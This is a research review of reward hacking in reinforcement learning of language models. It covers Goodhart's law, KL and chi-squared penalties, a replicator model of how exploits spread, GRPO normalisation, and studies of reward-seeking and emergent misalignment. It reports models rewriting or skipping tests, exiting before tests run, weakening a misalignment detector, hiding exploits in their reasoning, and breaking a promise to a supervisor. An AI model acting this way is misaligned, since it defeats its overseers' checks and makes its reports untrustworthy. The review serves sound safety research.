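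In adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately games the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in their 2022 experiments because their models were too weak, and they warned that their results might not extrapolate to models capable of it. Recent models are considerably stronger. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in METR's tests, though many of those tests were scored by programmed checks rather than a learned reward.

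### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a proxy does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

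Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply this idea to RLHF in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and ask whether a KL penalty can make up for errors in the reward. They also write the proxy as U = V + X. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential function of x.

Kwa and colleagues first consider a proxy whose scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy and have a finite average. They show that for any target average proxy reward and any limit on KL divergence, however strict, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If true quality is light-tailed, a small KL divergence cannot move its average far, so this policy is hardly better than the starting one. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although quality only returns to its starting level rather than dropping below it.

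The policy in their proof produces extremely overrated responses, but very rarely. Suppose the chance of a score above t under the starting policy is 1/t², so scores above 1,000 occur once in a million responses. A new policy that produces them 0.5% of the time gains more than 5 points on average, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.04. If it produces scores above a million instead, it needs them only 0.0005% of the time to gain as much, and the KL divergence falls below 0.0001. Gaining 5 points on average with the normally distributed scores of the best-of-16 example requires a KL divergence of at least 6.25.

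If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty reaches arbitrarily high quality as the developer reduces β, the weight on the penalty.

The result for light-tailed errors depends on the errors being independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only responses of middling quality receive noisy scores. Very high scores then come mostly from overrated, middling responses, and stricter selection no longer brings unlimited improvement. The result for heavy tails does not require independence. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) presents a version of the theory without that assumption.

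Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

They then searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would overrate. The best one scored about 2.2, while the chat model's responses averaged about 0.3. The chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write this sequence, so a policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from the chat model of about 13 and would gain only about 0.02 points of reward. This is reassuring about the reward models they tested, although they could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

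If a reward model's errors have light tails and are independent of quality, they should not make quality fall. But Gao and colleagues found that quality does fall when a policy optimises heavily against a small reward model. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors depend on quality. The features that earn undeserved reward may themselves make responses worse, as padding would in a summary with a length limit. They acknowledge other possible explanations, including that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not. Their experiments cannot show which explanation is right because they measured the distribution of scores, not errors.

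The heavy-tail theorem also does not establish whether training would find the policies it describes. Kwa and colleagues expect that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL divergence will more likely both keep growing, which leaves room for quality to improve. They are more worried about setups that adjust the penalty to hold KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the average reward is large, a policy held to that target can gain more by making rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other responses good.

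### Whether any imperfect proxy is safe

These results depend on how the errors are distributed. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a more general question: can a proxy differ from the true reward and still be safe to optimise? They call a pair of rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

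J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total reward under each of the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and no improvement on the proxy can lower the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only clean each room or leave it alone, this proxy is unhackable, because a plan with a lower true value never scores higher than a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which has twice the true value.

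Even the safe proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time earns 0.4 under the proxy but 1.4 under the true reward. The first policy scores higher under the proxy, even though it does far less cleaning.

Two rewards are unhackable over a set of policies if no switch between policies in the set raises expected reward under one while lowering it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is rare in environments with finitely many states and actions. If the set has volume, meaning that it includes every small adjustment to at least one policy's probabilities, two rewards can be unhackable over it only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact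 that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Two such sums that never disagree across a region with volume must rank everything in it the same way, unless one is constant there. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered, because that set also has volume.

Unhackable proxies are easier to obtain when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues argued that, for any true reward, a finite set with at least two distinguishable policies always allows a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state. The correction is necessary because two policies always lie on a line.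 If the true reward ranks one above the other, a non-trivial proxy must either keep that ranking, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or reverse it, which makes the pair of rewards hackable.

The theorem for broad sets shows that an exploit can exist, but not that training will find one, because the definition covers any two policies, whether or not training would move from one to the other. It includes policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which optimisation is unlikely to discover. For example, Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising hand-written proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

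The theorem also does not directly cover language models. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the set of policies it can represent has no volume in the theorem's sense. Skalse and colleagues show that some but not all infinite policy sets without volume allow unhackable proxies. They conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", which is plausible given how much a reward model gets wrong. They also claim that such rewards cannot be safely optimised, but this needs evidence about what training does to the policy.

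### A correlation that holds only near the start

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider unhackability too strict a standard for real proxies. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective for the behaviour they have in mind. They therefore require only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation, r, over the situations and actions that a base policy produces (in RLHF, the starting policy). They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. A policy can therefore lose much of an earlier improvement in true reward without meeting their definition of reward hacking.

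In one traffic simulation, a policy controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The programmed proxy is average speed, and the true reward is low total commuting time. These are correlated in ordinary driving, but a policy trained on speed alone learned to block the motorway on-ramps, which let the cars already on the motorway go faster and left everyone else waiting. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so such behaviour barely affects the correlation seen in ordinary driving.

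Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, it is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the new policy has moved. It is the average, over the new policy's behaviour, of how many times more likely each action has become, minus one. The result also assumes that the new policy does nothing that had zero probability under the base policy.

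The best-of-n example shows how cautious this limit is. With equal variation in quality and error, r is about 0.71. For the best of 4 responses, the proxy gain is 1.03 standard deviations and χ² is 1.29, so the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.32. For the best of 16, the proxy gain is 1.77 but χ² is 7.26, and the guarantee drops to −0.20. The actual true gains are 0.73 and 1.25, respectively. Correlation alone does not determine how bad the errors are on rare responses, so the formula has to allow for much worse errors than the normal distribution produces.

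The formula also suggests using a χ² penalty instead of the usual KL penalty. If training makes a response 22,000 times as likely, that response contributes about 10 to the average that defines KL divergence and about 22,000 to the one that defines χ². A χ² penalty is therefore much stronger on responses that the starting policy would almost never have written.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in RLHF, with a small reward model as the learned proxy and a larger one as the gold reward. For each method, they report the median of five runs at the best penalty strength.

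| Policy | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 |
| Trained with no penalty | 9.16 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Trained with a χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, the policy ended far below its starting point, which independent errors cannot explain. Either penalty prevented this drop. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs. Developers without a gold reward would find it harder to choose the best penalty strength. In other settings, the researchers trained a policy directly on the true reward to see how well it could do. They didn't do this for RLHF because they found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could exploit the larger reward model too.

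## Why a policy keeps using an exploit once it has found one

An error in the reward model does no harm until the policy samples a response that benefits from it. The first such response is usually an accident. If it scores above average, the update makes similar responses more likely. Later batches contain more of them, and training on those batches raises their probability again.

### How an exploit's share grows

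Suppose a policy's responses to a task fall into a few kinds of behaviour, and each kind earns a fixed average proxy reward r. Let p be the share of responses that belong to one kind. That behaviour supplies a fraction p of the samples, and each sample moves probability towards its own kind in proportion to its advantage, which here is r minus the average reward r̄. In the simplest model, its share therefore changes at the rate

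dp/dt = p(r − r̄)

where t measures the amount of training in arbitrary units. The solution is that each behaviour's share at time t is proportional to

p(0)e^(rt)

and dividing by the total makes the shares add up to one. Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to model how a variant spreads through a population.

A rare exploit catches up sooner than its starting share suggests, because growth is exponential. If an exploit earns 0.3 more reward than the behaviour it competes with and starts out ten times rarer, it catches up only ln(10)/0.3, or about 7.7 units of t, later. A behaviour with a starting share of zero never grows.

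An experiment at the UK AI Security Institute shows a tiny starting share growing in this way. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open language models on programming problems with a programmed reward for passing tests. They left three loopholes in the test software, one of which let a program exit with a success code before the tests ran. In one version of the experiment, they first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the loopholes. These models then used a loophole on their own extremely rarely, whereas the original models never did. Reinforcement learning turned both Olmo models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, into reliable exploiters in each of two runs. Two GPT-OSS models with the same preparation never began exploiting the loopholes regularly, so a starting share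 above zero is necessary but not sufficient.

### Three behaviours in competition

The following example uses invented numbers. The proxy scores the intended behaviour and the failures correctly, but gives the maximum score to an exploit that has a true value of zero.

| Behaviour | Starting share | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.699 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Failure | 0.300 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
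| Exploit | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0 |

The growth equation then gives these shares and average rewards:

| t | Intended | Failure | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.699 | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.973 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.982 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.971 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.634 | 0.000 | 0.366 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
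| 30 | 0.079 | 0.000 | 0.921 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

Until about t = 7, the policy mostly replaces failures with intended behaviour, and both rewards rise. The exploit has grown elevenfold by then, but it makes up only 1.1% of responses. After that, few failures remain, so the exploit mostly replaces intended behaviour. The exploit becomes more common than intended behaviour near t = 22.

The proxy curve flattens in between and then climbs again. In this model, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of reward across the policy's responses:

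dr̄/dt = average of (r − r̄)²

The learned reward rises at a rate of 0.076 at the start. The rate drops to about 0.0025 near t = 9, when almost every response earns 0.7, and recovers to about 0.0225 near t = 22, when the policy splits its responses evenly between the intended behaviour and the exploit. The exploit causes all of this second climb. True reward is already falling during the flattest part of the curve.

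Rare behaviours grow more slowly under an ordinary gradient step than in the growth equation. Language models turn scores θ into probabilities with softmax, which makes each p proportional to e^θ. If a policy has one score for each behaviour, the gradient of average reward with respect to θ is p(r − r̄). The growth equation leaves out the factor of p, so θ rises at the rate r − r̄. For an exploit with a share of 0.001, the ordinary gradient is a thousand times weaker. In the example, the exploit would at first lose share to the intended behaviour and would take thousands of times longer to overtake it.

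Real training does not exactly match either version of the example. All of a neural network's responses depend on the same parameters, so an exploit that earns a high reward on one prompt can become more likely on others. *SimHack* (2026) includes this effect in its simulations of training. Some algorithms also make unusually large updates for rare high-reward responses. The example is therefore useful for understanding the order of events, but it does not predict how many steps they take.

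The example holds an exploit's reward fixed, but that reward can also change during training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that try to rewrite the tests in coding tasks with a programmed reward. Their first attempts fail, and they go back to solving the problems legitimately for a while. Later they try rewriting the tests again and succeed. This fits the equation if r depends on the policy's skill. A failed exploit earns little reward, so its probability falls, and it can rise only once the policy is able to carry out the exploit.

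### What sustains it

An exploit's advantage is positive whenever it scores above the policy's average. As the policy uses the exploit more often, the average approaches the exploit's own score and the advantage falls to zero. The policy then stops increasing its use of the exploit, but nothing in the reward makes it use the exploit less.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a precise version of this for programmed rewards of 0 or 1. They compare two cases with the same prompts, checking program, starting policy and training algorithm. Every response the program accepts is correct in the first case, but some accepted responses are wrong in the second. The complete training record, including every response, score and gradient, has the same probability distribution in both cases, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell them apart, however much data it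 collects.

The same reasoning applies to a frozen reward model, because the update depends on a response's score and not on its true quality. It does not apply if someone adds new judgements during training, as the labellers did in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. People can also detect exploits by other means. For example, a programmer who reads the code can see that it exits before the tests run.

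A policy can learn not to use an exploit if the reward penalises it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3-mini was trained on coding tasks with one of two graders. When the grader checked only whether the unit tests passed, attempts to cheat by modifying the tests rose to nearly 80%. The policy learned not to cheat under the other grader, which penalised this tampering.

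An exploit gains a larger advantage on difficult prompts because honest attempts at them seldom earn any reward. If an exploit always passes the tests, its average reward is only 0.05 higher than that of honest attempts on a problem the policy solves honestly 95% of the time, but 0.95 higher on one it solves 5% of the time. Under the growth equation, the exploit gains on honest solutions 19 times as fast in the second case. When no honest attempt in a group passes, the group contributes to the update only if it contains an exploit, and the exploit is then the only behaviour that training reinforces. Golechha and colleagues saw more consistent exploitation, especially in their more capable models, after they switched to harder problems, of which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5%.

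The policy also almost stops sampling the alternatives. No share ever reaches zero in the growth equation, but training uses a finite number of samples. If the example continues to t = 50, the intended behaviour falls to about 0.02% of responses, and only about one in 73 groups of 64 responses contains it. If the developers then discover the exploit and change its reward to zero, every response in the other 72 groups is an exploit and scores zero, so those groups provide no signal about what to do instead. The policy can recover, but it has to rediscover the intended behaviour much as it first discovered the exploit. It has less to relearn if the developers fix the reward earlier.

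An exploit sometimes disappears even though the reward function hasn't changed. In several of the longer runs by Golechha and colleagues, the policy learned to exploit the tests, its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and it then learned the exploit again more robustly. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this but suspect it may be a quirk of the training method. The growth equation cannot produce such a collapse, because its average reward never falls.

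### A full-sized update from a tiny lead

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a single response that outscores the rest of its group gets a large advantage, however small its lead.

Let the winner score δ more than the other responses, which tie. It raises the group's mean by δ/G, so it stands above the mean by δ(G − 1)/G. The standard deviation of the group is δ√(G − 1)/G. Dividing one by the other gives

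advantage of the winner = √(G − 1)

The lead δ cancels. With groups of 64, as in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, the top response gets an advantage of about 7.9 whether it leads by 1 point or 0.01, and each of the others gets about −0.13. δ affects the advantages only if it is comparable to the small constant that some implementations add to the denominator, or if the implementation doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO.

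With a learned reward, a tiny lead of this kind may be entirely error in the reward model. The resulting updates will mostly cancel over many prompts if the model's small preferences are random, but they will add up if it consistently favours some feature, such as length.

The division also changes what happens in the three-behaviour example. A typical early group of 64 with one exploit also has about 45 intended responses and 18 failures. If each response scores exactly its behaviour's average, the scores in this group are widely spread and the exploit's advantage is about 1.7. Once the failures are gone, a group with one exploit has 63 intended responses, and the exploit's advantage is 7.9. Each sampled exploit therefore gets an update nearly five times as strong, just as the reward curve flattens.

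Group size also affects how strongly training reinforces a rare exploit. An exploit with a share of 0.001 appears in about 6% of groups of 64. A larger group is more likely to contain one and gives it a larger advantage, although each response counts for less in the group's average. If the other responses tie, the expected push towards a very rare exploit is proportional to √(G − 1), so it is three times as strong with groups of 64 as with groups of 8. Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration before the models trained on synthetic documents would learn the exploits, which they did by enlarging the groups and raising the cap on how far a step can increase a response's probability.

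*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) found that group size hardly affects the average course of training. Each of three models, trained on mathematics problems with a programmed reward, had nearly the same reward curve at both group sizes tested. This need not conflict with the previous point, because the paper's theory summarises a policy by its average reward, and a behaviour that makes up one response in a thousand barely affects that average.

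### What a KL penalty changes

The usual objective subtracts β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. For a few kinds of behaviour, the best policy under this objective has a simple form. Raising one behaviour's share at another's expense must bring no further gain, which requires

r − β log(p / p(0))

to be the same for every behaviour. Rearranging, each share at the optimum is proportional to

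p(0)e^(r/β)

This is the solution of the growth equation with 1/β in place of t. In the example, the best policy with β = 0.1 is the same one that unpenalised training reaches at t = 10, and 2.8% of its responses are exploits. With β = 0.05 the share is 37%, as at t = 20. The penalty therefore acts like a limit on the amount of training. It reduces the exploit's share but never to zero, and it also holds back improvement in the intended behaviour. The true reward in the example is highest at a β of about 0.14, which corresponds to stopping at t = 7.

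The exploit and the intended behaviour are equally common at the optimum when the reward gap divided by β equals the logarithm of the ratio of their starting shares:

0.3/β = ln(0.699/0.001), or β ≈ 0.046

Below this value, the exploit is the more common of the two. The threshold depends heavily on the reward gap. If the exploit earns a full point more than honest attempts, as it can on a problem the policy cannot solve, a β of 0.02 keeps the exploit in the minority only if it starts out more than e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times rarer. Golechha and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.005 and 0.02 in runs that described the loopholes to the model and asked it not to use them. All four models learned to exploit the tests at most of these settings. In further runs with the larger Olmo model, lower β values led to exploitation sooner.

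GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides the reward by its standard deviation but leaves the penalty unchanged. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), cited by Ghosh and colleagues, find that the penalty's effective strength is β multiplied by the standard deviation of the reward. At the start of the example, the standard deviation is about 0.28, so a β of 0.1 acts like one of 0.028. That is already below the threshold, so the exploit would take over under GRPO, although the same β would hold it to 2.8% under plain rewards. The effective strength falls further as the policy's rewards become more uniform.

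### When the exploit and the honest solution pay equally

A test suite usually gives the same score to a correct program and to one that cheats the tests. The reward gap between them is then zero, so the growth equation predicts that their ratio stays constant. If 27% of responses are correct at the start, 3% are exploits and 70% fail, the policy ends up with 90% correct responses and 10% exploits once the failures are gone. The share of exploits more than triples, even though they never earn more reward than correct programs.

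In a real policy, the balance can tip either way. Moya and colleagues derive a condition for exploits to become a larger share of the accepted responses. They use G for correct responses, H for exploits and N for rejected ones, and write s for the direction in the model's parameters that most increases the log-probability of each group. With q as the share of accepted responses that are exploits, q grows if and only if

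(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, called leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows with q, because exploits supply more of the reinforcement when they are more common.

For a policy with one adjustable score per group, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q. Exploits then become more common only if they already make up more than half of the accepted responses, so whichever behaviour starts in the majority takes over. In larger models, the first term depends on how much the responses have in common. Moya and colleagues simulated a simple policy with fixed features and a programmed reward, starting from three values of q. When exploits started at a tenth of accepted responses, correctness improved along with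 reward. At three-tenths, correctness improved at first and then declined, and at half it declined throughout.

The same researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The programmed reward checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that ended in the correct two digits but was wrong before that, so copying it was an exploit. They first trained the model on equal numbers of correct answers and exploits, mixed with some rejected answers, and then ran GRPO for 20 rounds. The checker accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The model therefore came to favor the exploit even though both kinds of answer earned the same reward and had been equally common in the examples. Copying a hint is presumably easier to learn than applying the rules, and it works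 the same way on every prompt.

### Whether the policy pursues reward

This arithmetic holds whether or not the policy wants reward or represents it in any way. The policy may have picked up a habit, such as exiting before the tests run, or it may work out what the grader rewards and do that. If the two kinds of policy behave alike in training, they earn the same reward. If a developer then closed the loophole, the habit would stop earning reward and fade, while a policy that pursues reward would be more likely to look for another way to get it.

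Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly produces something closer to habits than to a reward optimizer, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in which reward arrives after an action and strengthens whatever computation led to that action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's computations at that moment are about trash, so the reward strengthens those. The robot may later learn what the button does, but by then it has been reinforced for dealing with trash and never for seeking button presses.

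Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for reaching red objects. He also rejects the appeal to theorems in which reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the highest reward, because they assume that the agent explores enough to learn the reward for every action, which no real system does.

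Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he writes that he had expected systems to contain no information about reward early in training, so that thoughts about it could not be reinforced until other motives were in place. But language models are trained on text about reward and reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. In the growth equation, reasoning about reward therefore starts with a share above zero.

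Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on synthetic documents that portray Anthropic's Claude as prone to reward hacking but contain no examples of it. They describe the work as preliminary. In the largest model of one series, the share of responses with reasoning aimed at reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3%. In another experiment, they gave models ordinary supervised training, after which such reasoning was very rare, and then used reinforcement learning in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. All the models hacked more, but those that had read the documents showed substantially more reward-seeking. The same reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen different motives, depending on what the model has read.

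Turner still thinks his main claim holds. He argues that nearly all reward hacking seen in language models consists of unintended solutions to a task, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, rather than attempts to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the function was plainly broken. He also predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that tampers with its reward signal and chooses reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time.

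Some replies to his post question whether the distinction matters much. One commenter suggests that for OpenAI's o3, the goal to "solve the task" is closer to what gets rewarded than to what people intend, since it includes tampering with the test code. Such a model might never touch the reward signal itself and still be dangerous for similar reasons. Another replies that the distinction affects what developers should protect, because securing the software that computes the reward would be much more important if a model pursued the signal itself.

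Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested the broader form of reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. The first copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact form of Python loop, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The second learned the reverse. The grader gap is how much more often the first copy writes comprehensions than the second. It is positive if the copies follow the grader's preference and negative if they follow the other authority's.

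The researchers applied this to successive checkpoints of o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to rise from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed comparatively flat and small. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needed that tool to finish the task. Whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether its documents had described graders as rewarding honesty or as rewarding finishing by any means. Their post doesn't break down the run's rewards into programmed and learned ones.

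This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen something more general than a particular exploit. But it comes from a single training run, and it does not contradict Turner's narrower claim. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval in itself or uses it to protect some other goal. They also note that a model can hack without seeking reward, for example by always adding a marker that skips difficult tests. Hacking and reward-seeking do seem related. The grader gap was 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a similar model based on Kimi K2.5.

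A model that learns to exploit its reward can also begin to behave badly in ways that earn no reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model about possible exploits, then trained it with programmed rewards in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to exploit the environments, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about malicious goals. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage*, when the researchers asked the model to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training with RLHF made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks.

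Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce this with open models. The models consistently exploited the tests, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the runs that relied on synthetic documents alone, the models that learned to hack behaved badly in 15 to 65% of cases on the Frame Colleague evaluation, but in at most 15% on each of the other three. In two of the four models, the documents had already increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, so exploiting the tests cannot be the whole explanation.

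These results are hard to explain if training only strengthens a narrow habit. They are also not good evidence of reward-seeking, because sabotaging a safety tool does not obviously earn reward. Golechha and colleagues favour another explanation, that a model generalises from doing bad things to being a bad model. They suggest this may depend on how strong the model's self-concept is and whether it has learned to treat reward hacking as wrong.

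A model's written reasoning does not settle the question. Turner notes that "to get higher reward, I should do X" could express a real motive, be a loose way of talking about doing well, or repeat a pattern from text about AI. The reasoning can also omit the exploit, as in some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, where models reasoned as if they were solving the problem properly and then submitted an exploit. This happened more often with a higher KL penalty, but the team compared only a few runs and does not claim that the penalty caused it.

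The answer may also differ between training runs. Golechha and colleagues used environments with only three loopholes, and they suspect that the three exploits themselves were the simplest thing for a model to learn. With a much wider variety of loopholes, memorising each exploit would become harder than learning a general method for finding them, but they have not yet tested this.

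## When exploitation starts during training

An exploit rarely has a clear starting point. A policy may produce it once in thousands of samples long before training makes it common, so researchers choose a threshold and call the first step that passes it the onset. The measured onset therefore depends on the threshold. Suppose an exploit begins as one response in 1,000 and displaces a single other behaviour at the rate the growth equation predicts. It makes up 10% of responses after about 68% of the time it needs to reach half, and 25% after about 84%. If it reaches half at step 200, it reached 10% at about step 136.

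Most experiments that measure when exploitation starts use a programmed reward, because a second program can then check whether each response really solved the task. The main exception uses an AI judge instead.

### A judge with a known bias

An ordinary judge gives one score, which mixes its opinion of the answer with whatever biases it has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL that keeps the two apart. One judge scores each response from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. A second judge looks only for one irrelevant feature, such as praise for the response itself, and returns 1 if the feature is there and 0 if it is not. The policy's reward is

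reward = clean score + 0.5 × feature

Training uses only the total, but the researchers record both parts, so they can see how much of the reward comes from the bias.

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, with the larger Qwen3.5-27B as both judges. The prompts came from either VerInstruct, a set of tasks with detailed instructions, or HealthBench, a set of health questions. The experiments tested four biases on each set, one per run: a preference for particular words or phrases (such as "feel free" in a closing line), a warm tone with good wishes, self-praise, or a rigid format.

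The onset rule combines two measurements, each smoothed over five steps. The mean gap between the reward and the clean score must reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, and the feature must appear in at least 15, 20, 25 or 30% of the highest-scoring responses. Wang and colleagues tried all 12 combinations of these thresholds and reported the most frequent result and the range. Each bonus is worth 0.5, so a mean gap of 0.08 means 16% of responses earn it. The rule does not require the clean score to fall.

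| Prompts | Bias | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | tone | none | – | – |
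| HealthBench | format | none | – | – |

Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without an onset, the policy hardly ever produced the feature and would have needed much longer to find it. They did not extend the runs to check.

The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. It divides the odds that a successful response (one with a clean score above 0.5) has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful response has it. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues found that biases with higher ratios tended to have earlier onsets. They attribute this to training for quality, which also reinforces any feature that good answers happen to share, so the feature becomes more common before the policy has learned anything about the bonus.

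The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is about −0.83, but it is based on only six runs. If the two were unrelated, six runs would still give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Only two of the odds ratios exceed 1, both slightly. The clearest pattern in the table is that self-praise, which at first appeared mostly in poor answers, took hold late on both sets of prompts.

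Wang and colleagues repeated the HealthBench words run and the VerInstruct format run with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Their figures do not support their conclusion that the relationship holds for every bonus size. With both new bonuses, the words run had the lower odds ratio but reached its onset more than 180 steps sooner. If the ratio is calculated from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60, the run with the lower ratio reached its onset first at all three bonus sizes.

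The difficulty of producing the feature may matter more here. Wang and colleagues distinguish discoverability, how early a policy finds a bias, from exploitability, how fast it exploits the bias afterwards. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. When the researchers asked the starting policy directly for each feature, it produced the favoured words every time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. They use this to explain the format's slow growth after onset, but a feature that the policy often fails to produce would presumably also take longer to reach the threshold.

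Exploitation started earlier with a larger bonus, though less than proportionally. In the HealthBench words runs, it started at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may partly explain this, since it reduces the effect of the bonus's size.

The "clean" judge is also a language model and has its own biases. Two of the researchers scored responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. This error affects the odds ratios and any small movement in the clean score, but not the gap, which depends only on the bonus. The harm from the exploits was also visible on separate benchmarks. On IFBench, which tests instruction following with programmed checks, the starting policy scored 31.7 and a policy trained without a bias scored 33.3. The policy that learned self-praise scored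 23.7, the lowest of the group, although its onset was the latest.

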